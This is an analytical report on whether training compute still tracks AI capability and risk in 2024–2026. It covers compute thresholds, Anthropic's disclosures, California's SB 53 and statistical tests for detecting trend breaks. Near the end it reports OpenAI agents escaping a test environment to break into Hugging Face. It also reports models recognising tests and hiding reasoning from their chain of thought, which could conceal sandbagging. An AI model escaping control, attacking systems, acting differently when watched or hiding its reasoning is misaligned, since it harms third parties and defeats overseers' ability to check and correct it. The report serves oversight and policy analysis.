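In the earlier formula, reasoning models could have raised the level of capability at a given amount of compute, changed the slope, or increased the scatter. The rise in level is the clearest of these effects. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. It also reports that METR's time horizons began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024.

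April is five months before the first reasoning model. That gap might suggest another cause, or it may come from the method, because a trend line that can bend but not jump has to start rising early to meet a later jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for jumps. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

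The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so the level may have risen much less in other fields.

In Epoch AI's table of scores, the best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December. At the earlier pace, it would have risen by about four points. DeepSeek's V3, released in late December, scored 133.1. R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released 25 days later, scored 139.7.

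The slope, meaning the points gained for each tenfold increase in compute, is harder to judge. Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.5 points more than the 70B version, which is a slope of about 4.6 if Meta trained both on the same amount of text. The slope between the two gpt-oss models, which do use reasoning, is about 4.1. The slope therefore seems not to have changed much, but each score has a margin of error of several points, which could hide even a large change.

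At a slope of four to five points, larger training runs explain little of the progress. Epoch AI estimates that o3 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which would account for about two points of its 21-point lead. Much of the rest must come from better methods, better data and longer thinking.

A 10^25 FLOP threshold set in 2023 would miss some capable models that think longer before answering. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a seventieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B a year earlier, yet it scored almost eight points higher. If OpenAI distilled it from a larger model, that figure leaves out a lot of compute, but gpt-oss-20b's own training compute is still far below the threshold.

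Scatter also grew. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The two hardly differed in size or pre-training, but the reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher, which is more than a tenfold increase in compute would add at the slopes above. Since September 2024 the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and the best other models only 6, so the gap between the two groups has widened.

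Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and says it is false that training compute determines the capability of the leading models. Ansari is right if "determines" means that compute alone is enough to predict a model's capability. But Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine first. The gpt-oss comparison supports this, since more training compute helped when the developer, release date and methods were the same.

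Whether the change was a break depends on how large it was compared with ordinary progress between reviews of the threshold. If efficiency ordinarily triples each year, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress, and this one arrived within a few months. Even at MIRI's highest estimate of 60-fold a year, an authority reviewing its threshold every two months would have expected only about a twofold gain between reviews, so for that authority the tenfold gain was a break in the level. An authority that took two years to revise its rule would have faced about as large a change from ordinary progress alone, even at threefold a year.

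## What do the models of 2026 show?

Reasoning models made training compute a poorer guide to capability in 2024 and 2025. The most important evidence for 2026 is a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, a leading company was building some of its best models with less compute than the better-known American threshold.

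### What Anthropic disclosed

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier and some used well below 10^26 FLOPs. He concluded that compute tracks the pace of the frontier less closely than people expect, and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Kaplan published the same claim on the same day, and IT之家 reports him as saying that many of the models used far less than 10^26 FLOPs. Both men work for Anthropic, so Kaplan's statement isn't independent confirmation.

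In these accounts, neither man gives a total for any single model, explains how Anthropic counts compute, or mentions an outside check. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Anthropic sells models in several sizes. Kaplan lists them from smallest to largest as Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and perhaps only the largest took more than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish's remark about the frontier suggests that some of the models below that threshold weren't small, but he doesn't say which models he means.

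The method of counting training compute could matter just as much. In the essay *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh argues that AI models have improved mainly through more and better data, and that companies use a lot of compute to make that data. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times so that the developer can train it on the successes. A total that left out the compute used for those attempts, or for text that a larger model wrote to train a smaller one, could be far too low.

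In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and, instead of releasing it, had used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that Sonnet had learned from data generated by a larger unreleased model. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, and they can't tell whether the models of 2026 learned from larger unreleased models either.

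Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. McCandlish was arguing for a lower compute threshold, and low totals support that argument. But he said a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and he admitted publishing the information would help competitors. These disadvantages make the claim more believable, but no more precise.

### A figure ten times higher

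Four days before McCandlish's statement, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a very different impression of the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it would be about 100 times below the compute of leading models, roughly 10^27 FLOP. The article doesn't name the models or give a source for the number. Sacks's argument against a low threshold is stronger if the leading models are very large.

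Sacks's figure is about what the old trend would predict. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Fourfold growth a year from that level gives about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP on Ord's estimate, if reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training. The same growth rate from there gives 1.4 × 10^27. These extrapolations show only that 10^27 is plausible for the largest models, and Sacks may have been extrapolating too.

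Both men could be right, because Sacks was talking about the leading models in general and McCandlish about most of one company's models. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. If Anthropic matched a rival's 10^27 model with less than 10^26, its training would be more than ten times as efficient. A ranking by compute would then place Anthropic's models too low, as in the earlier case of a company that keeps a better method secret. But neither figure is reliable enough to show that this gap exists.

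### Better methods or smaller training runs?

Low training compute totals at the frontier could mean that efficiency rose at about the expected rate, that it jumped, or that training runs grew less than forecast. These explanations overlap, because if training runs grew slowly while capability rose quickly, something other than training compute must also have raised capability.

People could have predicted that models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would become very capable. Even if efficiency rose only threefold a year after President Biden's order of October 2023, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of that time with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026. McCandlish's statement is surprising because it says frontier models also stayed below 10^26 FLOP, when most people had expected the leading companies to use their better methods in ever larger runs.

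The cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a rough idea of how slowly Anthropic's training compute may have grown. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* quotes Amodei as saying that the model cost "a few $10M's" and that Anthropic trained it in early 2024. If that means $30 million, it would have bought 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's prices, or about 2 × 10^25 at the cost implied by Llama's chip-hours. If compute had then grown fourfold a year, a similar model would have used between 3 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. If its successor stayed below 10^26, Anthropic's compute grew by at most 1.5- to 2.2-fold a year.

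Companies had good reasons not to sell larger models. According to Understanding AI, Google and Anthropic spent 2024 releasing mid-sized models that matched or beat their largest earlier ones. Larger models also cost more to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a company that could get most of a large model's ability from a smaller one had little reason to sell the large one. Bloomberg and The Information reported that the year's big training runs had disappointed the companies, but SemiAnalysis disputed this. Either way, the largest models on sale were smaller than earlier growth suggested they would be. Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 fits this pattern.

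It is harder to say whether the whole industry fell short. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning, forecast in 2025 that developers would have trained 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. If the number of new models above 10^26 doubled every year from 2025, a fifth of the 2028 total, or 9 to 30 models, would exist by the end of 2026. Their forecast for thresholds that move with the largest training run gives a similar number. If the largest run is at 10^27, as Sacks's figure suggests, about 15 models should pass 10^26, one order of magnitude below it, in a year.

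A dozen companies could produce that many models even if most of Anthropic's were smaller, so the disclosure doesn't refute the forecast. A count of models above the line would be a better test, but most such counts depend on outsiders' estimates. McCandlish says those estimates have been too high for Claude. A model that outsiders put at 2 × 10^26 but that actually took 8 × 10^25 would be wrongly counted as above the line. For now, the evidence that training runs grew less than forecast is fairly good for Anthropic and for OpenAI in 2025, but weak for everyone else.

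#### How much efficiency would the totals require?

On the older estimates, training compute grew about fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, which together improved models as much as a 12-fold yearly increase in compute would have. If Anthropic's compute did grow only 1.5- to 2.2-fold a year, efficiency had to rise about 5- to 8-fold a year to keep the same pace. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that training costs for a given ability fell about fourfold a year, which is slightly below that range. Ho's best guess of tenfold is above it.

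But capability has been improving faster. If Claude's progress sped up by about 90 percent, as the best score on Epoch AI's index did, and if a point on the index always corresponds to the same number of orders of magnitude, the combined gain would have to be about 110-fold a year. Better methods would then have to supply 50- to 75-fold, which is at or above the top of Ho's range. Reasoning's tenfold gain, spread over two years, accounts for 3.2-fold a year of that, which leaves 16- to 24-fold for everything else.

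This calculation is rough, especially in converting index points to compute. If it is right, reasoning and the old threefold yearly rate leave a further 5- to 8-fold gain a year unexplained, which is more than reasoning contributed. That gain could have come from a second jump or from many smaller improvements.

Kaplan's figures include more examples of improvement after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively.

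#### Signs of a jump at OpenAI

The best evidence for a jump in 2026 comes from OpenAI's published loss figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and dropped further with the next internal model. Progress had come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, but now pre-training was improving quickly too.

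Some of this shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Ord worries that the curve is an artefact, and thezvi, who doubts it, notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and the loss per token would look too high from GPT-4o onwards. That could hide some of the progress in the flat part of the curve, but it wouldn't explain the later fall unless the tokenizer changed again.

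Even a real fall in loss doesn't show that efficiency jumped, because a company can also lower loss with a larger training run. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI credited the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. A compute threshold would have caught the new models if larger runs lowered the loss, but might have missed them if better methods did. OpenAI would have to publish the training compute for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 to separate the two causes.

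#### Size and misbehaviour

Capability is only part of risk. Kaplan's article includes a rare comparison of model size with a measure more directly related to risk, Anthropic's automated test of how often its models act against their developers' or users' intentions. Lower scores mean better behaviour, and the scores fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

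Heim and Koessler said they didn't know whether more capable models would do more harm, because each failure would be worse, or less, because they would fail less often. These scores are weak evidence that more capable models fail less often. But Kaplan warns that models are getting better at recognising tests, so the larger ones may score well because they notice they are being tested. A well-behaved model can also be dangerous if someone steals it or gets around its safeguards.

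### What open models show about smaller runs

Outsiders can learn more about the training compute of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Anyone can see how large such a model is, and if the developer also says how much text it was trained on, the 6ND formula gives the training compute. The smaller gpt-oss model, which beat Llama 3.1 405B with a fraction of its compute, is one example. The larger gpt-oss model scored about four points higher than the smaller one and used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, only half the EU's threshold.

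Open models have also moved closer to the best closed ones. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to matching American models seven to ten months older. More recently, Dwarkesh cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models lag by only four months. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since Amodei was judging one company's model and had reason to play down a competitor. Still, they suggest a narrowing gap, which agrees with the rest of the evidence.

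A short lag doesn't by itself mean that open developers use little compute. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, a developer who is t months behind can match the older model with g^(t/12) times less compute:

| Yearly rise in efficiency | Saving after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.8-fold | 6.8-fold |
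| 60-fold | 3.9-fold | 11-fold | 30-fold |

If the leading closed model took 10^27 FLOP to train, an open developer four months behind would still need at least 2.6 × 10^26 to match it, even at the highest rate of progress. If an open model did so with 10^25, ordinary progress couldn't explain a hundredfold saving in four months. Either the closed model would have taken much less than 10^27, or the open developer would have learned from someone else's model.

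Dwarkesh thinks AI developers commonly learn from others. He argues that followers can copy better data by collecting a closed model's answers through its public interface. They can't copy its design or training tricks that way. If those mattered most, he reasons, followers would find it harder to catch up. This is plausible, but published research and employees who change jobs also spread training methods, so followers could be close behind for other reasons.

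If he is right, some open models have low compute totals partly because they depend on earlier, larger training runs, so they are weak evidence that a small developer could reach a new capability first. Anthropic's unnamed frontier models are more relevant to that question, but outsiders can't check them.

### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

The dispute over compute totals also affects how people explain a regulatory failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. McCandlish blames reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations, while press reports attribute it to the law's narrow definition of an incident.

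National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An incident counts if death or injury results from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from the developer losing control of the model. It also counts if a catastrophic risk becomes real, or if a frontier model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

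Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. A break-in at a software company would normally fall far short of that. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

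Both explanations can be true, because the reporting duty depends on both the model's training compute and the kind of incident. The agents may have run on a model below 10^26 FLOP, and the duty might then not have applied however much harm they did. But lowering the compute threshold alone would probably not have made the incident reportable, since losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt. The rule about deception requires no injury, so if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, the model's training compute might have determined whether the law applied.

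McCandlish also can't verify his explanation himself. He says Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other companies use, so he would need OpenAI or the state to confirm that OpenAI's model was below the line.

California's proposals suggest that the definition of an incident was the larger problem. The state's Government Operations Agency published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the report's recommendations, which include wider reporting of incidents and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* says developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. That change would have applied directly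 to the Hugging Face attack, if the rules covered the model or its developer.

Neither the CalMatters list nor the Random Lengths News summary includes a lower compute threshold. A summary can leave out such a detail, so this doesn't prove McCandlish wrong about the state's reasoning, but it makes it less likely that the officials saw the compute line as the main cause.

A missed incident matters more under SB 53 than it would under many other laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law was meant to produce evidence about AI risks on which lawmakers could base later rules. In the first serious test, that evidence came through channels other than the law. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August, as *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported. In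 November, the state's attorney general sued the company over the attack and, according to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026), at least 80 other incidents.

The compute threshold has a clearer effect on the duty to publish transparency reports. Before a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish a report that includes the results of its safety assessments. If McCandlish's totals are right and Anthropic counts compute as the law does, most of the Claude models of 2026 were not frontier models under the law, and Anthropic could have released them without a report. It has still published safety documents for several recent models, including the documents from which Kaplan took his misbehaviour scores.

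## What measurements would reveal a change?

Outsiders could not settle the disputes about the models of 2026 because nobody keeps a regular public record of how much compute each model took to train, what it can do and what harm it has caused. Six indicators, updated every six months, would provide most of that record. They respond to different kinds of change, so an authority that watched only the ranking of models, for example, would miss a better training method that every developer adopts.

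### The compute that a capability requires

The simplest indicator is the least training compute anyone has used to reach a fixed score. If efficiency improves threefold a year, this record falls by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A sudden break would appear as a record far below that line. For example, if the record was 10^26 FLOP a year ago, gradual improvement would bring it to about 3.3 × 10^25 now. A model that reached the score with 3 × 10^24 would have used about a tenth of the forecast compute.

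The record for the least compute used to reach a given score depends on a single model, so one mistaken compute estimate can set a false record that stands for years. The real minimum may also be lower than the record, because perhaps nobody has tried to reach that score with less compute.

The test conditions also have to stay the same. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with 10^24 FLOP matched models trained with 10^25 by using 14 times as many tokens, so the series needs a limit on tokens per answer. Distilled models need their own series. Epoch AI notes that a full count of their compute would include the student's training, the teacher's training and the compute the teacher used to produce its outputs. Meta, for instance, distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

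A sturdier indicator uses every new model instead of only the record-holder. The analyst fits a line to past models, keeps it fixed, and measures how far each new model lies above it:

surplus = (score − a − b × log10(C)) / b

As before, a is the level, b is the slope and C is training compute in units of 10^25 FLOP. A model's surplus is its actual score minus its predicted score, divided by the slope to convert points into orders of magnitude of compute. With the invented level of 100 and slope of 10, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP should score about 105. If it scores 112, its surplus is about 0.7, so it does as well as an older model with about five times the compute.

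The average surplus rises by the same amount every half-year if the link weakens gradually, and all at once if it breaks suddenly. If the surplus rises only for one company's models, the average moves less and the spread between models grows.

The estimated rate of decline depends on the choice of models. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly fall for the most capable models and about a ninefold yearly fall, with a range from 3 to 40, for the models with the largest surplus at each date. An analyst who switched from the first group to the second partway through would report a speed-up that hadn't happened.

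### Whether compute still picks out the right models

An analyst can test whether compute still ranks models correctly by comparing models released in the same half-year and counting the pairs in which the one with more compute scores higher. Staying within one half-year removes most of the effect of improving methods. The share of such pairs would be 100 percent if compute ranked models perfectly and about 50 percent if it were useless for ranking them. Gradual weakening would lower the share slowly, perhaps from 90 to 85 percent over a couple of years, while a sudden break would push it towards 50 percent within one or two half-years.

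Five models make only ten pairs. Even if compute were unrelated to capability, the model trained with more compute would be the more capable one in at least eight pairs about 12 percent of the time. An analyst therefore has to combine pairs from several half-years, which delays the result.

The ranking can also get worse when the link hasn't changed. If the leading developers all train with similar amounts of compute, small differences in data or method decide which model comes out ahead. The table keeps the earlier slope of 10 points and scatter of 3 points, and changes only how widely the models differ in compute.

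| Spread of training compute (standard deviation, in orders of magnitude) | Correlation between compute and capability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 |

Ten times as much compute would still add ten points after the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.32, so the fall would not show that compute had stopped mattering. Counting the pairs of models that compute puts in the wrong order has the same weakness. With these numbers, that happens about 1 percent of the time if one model used ten times as much compute as the other, but 24 percent of the time if it used only twice as much.

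The remedy is to include smaller models as well as the leaders, count only pairs that differ widely in compute, and publish the slope and scatter along with the correlation. A ranking of the leaders alone is unreliable because they are so close together. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another, and at the average slope, roughly tripling compute would close that gap.

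For a regulator, the most practical indicator may be the score of the best model below a legal compute threshold and how far it trails the best model of any size. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a model seven points behind the leader is about six months behind. If the link weakens gradually, the best model below the threshold would improve steadily, and its lag may shrink a little each year. A sudden break would cut the lag sharply, for example from a year to a month. If McCandlish is right that models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026, the lag at that threshold was at times close to zero.

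This lag can shrink just because more developers are building small models. With a scatter of 3 points, the best of five equally good models will score about 3.5 points above their average by luck, and the best of twenty about 5.6 points. Developers might also deliberately stop just short of a threshold. Many models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and hardly any at 1.1 × 10^25 would suggest this and be a good reason to examine the models just below the threshold.

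### How developers spend their compute

A change in how developers divide compute between pre-training and fine-tuning can give early warning, because a developer knows the split during training, before anyone can test the finished model. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The largest case Heim and Koessler knew of took about 14 percent, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training.

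A rise of a few percentage points a year in post-training's share of total training compute would be a gradual change. If the share jumps from a tenth to half between one model and the next, the past relationship between compute and capability may no longer apply, because it was estimated from models that learned nearly everything in pre-training. The new model need not be more dangerous, since the extra post-training may have achieved little, but a regulator would have a reason to test it before the next review.

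The share of compute used for inference is harder to interpret. Transformer cites a 2025 estimate that OpenAI used 44 percent of its compute for inference. Much of that presumably served customers, so the figure could rise just because ChatGPT became more popular. A useful report would separate compute for serving customers from compute for generating training data, and include the average number of tokens per answer.

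Some of the compute used to develop a model doesn't fit into either pre-training or post-training. Developers train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and may generate millions of answers to do so. OpenAI's researchers credited such models with part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Epoch AI notes that regulators' compute counts leave them out. The developers of the language model Kimi K2 used AI models to build practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. A reporting form that covers only pre-training and post-training would miss these uses, and a break in the link between compute and risk could start in one of them.

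### Incidents by training compute

Counting serious incidents by the training compute of the model involved comes closer to measuring risk than the other indicators, which measure capability or how developers reach it. If a growing share of incidents involves models below a compute threshold, the threshold is becoming less useful, regardless of benchmark results. A slow rise in that share would indicate gradual weakening, while a sudden cluster of such incidents might indicate a break.

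The count has to allow for how much people use each model. Suppose 12 serious incidents in a year involve models above a compute threshold and three involve models below it. If people used the larger models eight times as much, those models were involved in half as many incidents per hour of use, so their higher count would not by itself support the link.

Serious incidents are also rare, so the statistics are weak. If models below the threshold are involved in two a year on average, five or more will occur by chance in about 5 percent of years. If the true rate doubled to four, an authority that treated five or more as an alarm would still miss the change in 63 percent of years. Changes in reporting rules can also produce a jump. If California began to require reports of any loss of control, as its officials have proposed, the number of recorded incidents would rise even if the models behaved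 as before.

### Four ways to look for a change

Statisticians have several tools for finding changes in a series like these, and each suits a different situation.

A rolling regression is the easiest to understand. The analyst fits a line relating capability to compute for models from the past 12 months, moves the window forward by a month or a half-year, and fits it again. Plotting the level and slope from each fit shows whether they are changing. But a short window contains few models, which makes the estimates imprecise. With ten models, a scatter of 3 points around the line, and a spread of half an order of magnitude in compute, a true slope of 10 points per order of magnitude could easily be estimated as anywhere from 6 to 14.

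Ruiloba Portilla did something similar for inference, fitting a separate line relating test scores to tokens for each half-year. On most of the tests, the slopes rose and fell without a clear trend. They were steadier in the periods with more models, so much of the movement was probably noise.

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, asks whether the relation changed at a date the analyst already has in mind, such as the release of the first reasoning models in September 2024. The analyst fits one line to the whole period, then two separate lines, one before the date and one after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The test checks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

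F = ((S1 − S2) / 2) / (S2 / (n − 4))

The test statistic is F = ((S1 − S2) / 2) / (S2 / (n − 4)), where S1 is the sum of the squared errors around the single line, S2 is the sum around the two separate lines, and n is the number of models. The 2 counts the numbers that the second line adds, a level and a slope, and the 4 counts the levels and slopes of both lines. If 40 models give an S1 of 4.14 and an S2 of 3.24, F is 5. If nothing had changed, F would exceed about 3.3 only 5 percent of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of a change.

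A test that finds a change at a particular date is good evidence only if the analyst chose the date for some reason other than the data. Someone who notices a jump in a chart and then tests that date will find "significant" changes in pure noise.

The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding breaks whose dates aren't known in advance. It tries every permitted way of cutting the record into two, three or more pieces and picks the cuts that leave the smallest errors. It then tests whether each extra cut reduces the errors by more than chance would explain. Trying many dates makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold. For a single break of this kind, F would have to exceed roughly 6 instead of 3.3, so the 5 in the example would no longer be enough.

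The method also needs a minimum number of models on each side of a break. A common minimum is 15 percent of the record, or six models out of 40. At five models per half-year, the method could not find a break until more than six months after it happened, so it is good for identifying past changes but poor for early warning.

A CUSUM chart, which engineers first used to monitor factory production, works better as an alarm. The name is short for cumulative sum. Each half-year, the analyst compares the new average surplus with the forecast and divides the difference by its standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the average. The result, z, goes into a running total:

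new total = old total + z − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

Subtracting 0.5 keeps small chance differences from adding up. If the alarm is set at a total of 2 and the forecast line is right, a false alarm should occur about once in twenty years. The chart is good at catching small, lasting changes. In the example below, if a new method made every model 1.4 times as efficient, no single half-year would look unusual, but the chart would typically signal a change in the fourth half-year.

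### How soon a change would show

Suppose efficiency has improved threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3. Five new models come out each half-year. The standard error of their average surplus is

0.3 / √5 ≈ 0.13

Ordinary drift raises the average by 0.24 each half-year. If every developer adopts a tenfold improvement at the start of a half-year, the average rises by a further 1.0. That extra rise is more than seven standard errors, so it would be easy to detect.

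A doubling of the drift is much harder to see. Models released in the first half-year have had, on average, only three months of faster progress, so their average is just 0.12 above the forecast, less than one standard error. In the second half-year the gap reaches 0.36, or 2.7 standard errors. The change stands out after about a year, which is also when the CUSUM chart would raise its alarm.

By then, the compute needed for a dangerous capability would have fallen ninefold instead of threefold. Even a regulator with good monitoring would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of three before it had solid evidence of the change.

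A scatter of 0.3 is probably too low. Epoch AI gives 90 percent intervals of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini, 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. If scores rise by four to five points per order of magnitude of compute, as recent models suggest, the uncertainty in these scores alone equals about 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude. Errors in the compute estimates and real differences between developers add to the scatter. The next table shows the effect of a larger scatter.

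| Scatter of individual models | Standard error with five models | Size of a tenfold step | When a doubled drift exceeds two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 7.5 standard errors | After 1 year |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 3.7 standard errors | After 1.5 years |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 2.2 standard errors | After 2.5 years |

Halving the standard error would take four times as many models. The forecast is also uncertain, because it comes from a line fitted to past models. With four years of earlier data, that uncertainty raises the error from 0.13 to about 0.18, so even in the best case a doubled drift is barely detectable after a year.

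The tenfold step is so easy to see only because everyone adopts it at once. If one company finds the improvement and keeps it secret, one of the five new models rises by 1.0 and the average rises by 0.2, or 1.5 standard errors, which would hardly attract attention. But that model would lie more than three standard deviations above the line, so an analyst should look at individual models as well as averages. An outlier could also be the result of a wrong compute figure, so the analyst should check the figure with the developer.

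Ho and colleagues report much faster detection. They simulated a sudden doubling in the rate at which capabilities grow, then fitted a line that could bend once at any date. With moderate noise, they found the bend within two to three months. But the method also gave false alarms in 38 percent of simulations with no change, and in 54 percent in some settings. If a real acceleration happened in one of every five periods and the method always detected it, only about 40 percent of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate.

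In the simulations, noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long, while an eightfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold one. On real data, the method found the acceleration of April 2024, the clearest recent change in the pace of AI, but its estimate of 1.95 fell just short of the twofold threshold and would not have triggered an alarm.

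Watching more indicators also produces more false alarms. If each of six independent indicators has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each review, at least one will go off in about 26 percent of reviews. An authority would do well to investigate a single alarm and wait until several indicators agree before acting.

### When the data mislead

Measurements can give a different result when they include models that companies have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, drew on unusually wide access to the company. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi writes that with only the released models, one could argue that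 there had been a single step at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate since, but the unreleased models made that argument untenable.

The same company's progress could look like a sudden break or a gradual change speeding up, depending on which models the analyst is allowed to see. METR's estimate concerns capability over time, not capability for a given amount of compute, so without compute totals an outsider can't tell how much of the faster progress came from larger training runs.

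Benchmarks can understate progress when models approach the top score. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, an improvement that raises a model's score from 50 to 73 percent on one benchmark raises it only from 95 to 98 percent on an easier one with the same steepness. New, harder benchmarks avoid this problem, but few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult such benchmarks are. If later results correct the estimate, the scores of past models can shift too, so an analyst should recalculate the whole series each time and keep the old versions.

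Companies also differ in what they train their models to do. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability would predict, and worse on one that requires identifying where photographs were taken. A general score averages out these differences, so it could miss a company's specialisation in a dangerous skill. Tracking cyberattack and biology capabilities separately would produce noisier data than a general index but measure the risk more directly.

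Pre-training loss avoids some of these problems because it has stayed useful from GPT-2 to the models of 2026. OpenAI proposes it as a shared measure but points out that nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error (the loss above the floor), while a fall from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two fifths. If capability follows the avoidable error, progress would speed up even while the loss kept falling steadily. According to IT之家, Kaplan adds that developers could manipulate the loss if it became an official limit, and that they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which it doesn't capture.

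More worryingly, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI expects this awareness to increase. IT之家 reports that Kaplan said Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked to, and that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Researchers may therefore learn less from a model's written reasoning about whether it is holding back.

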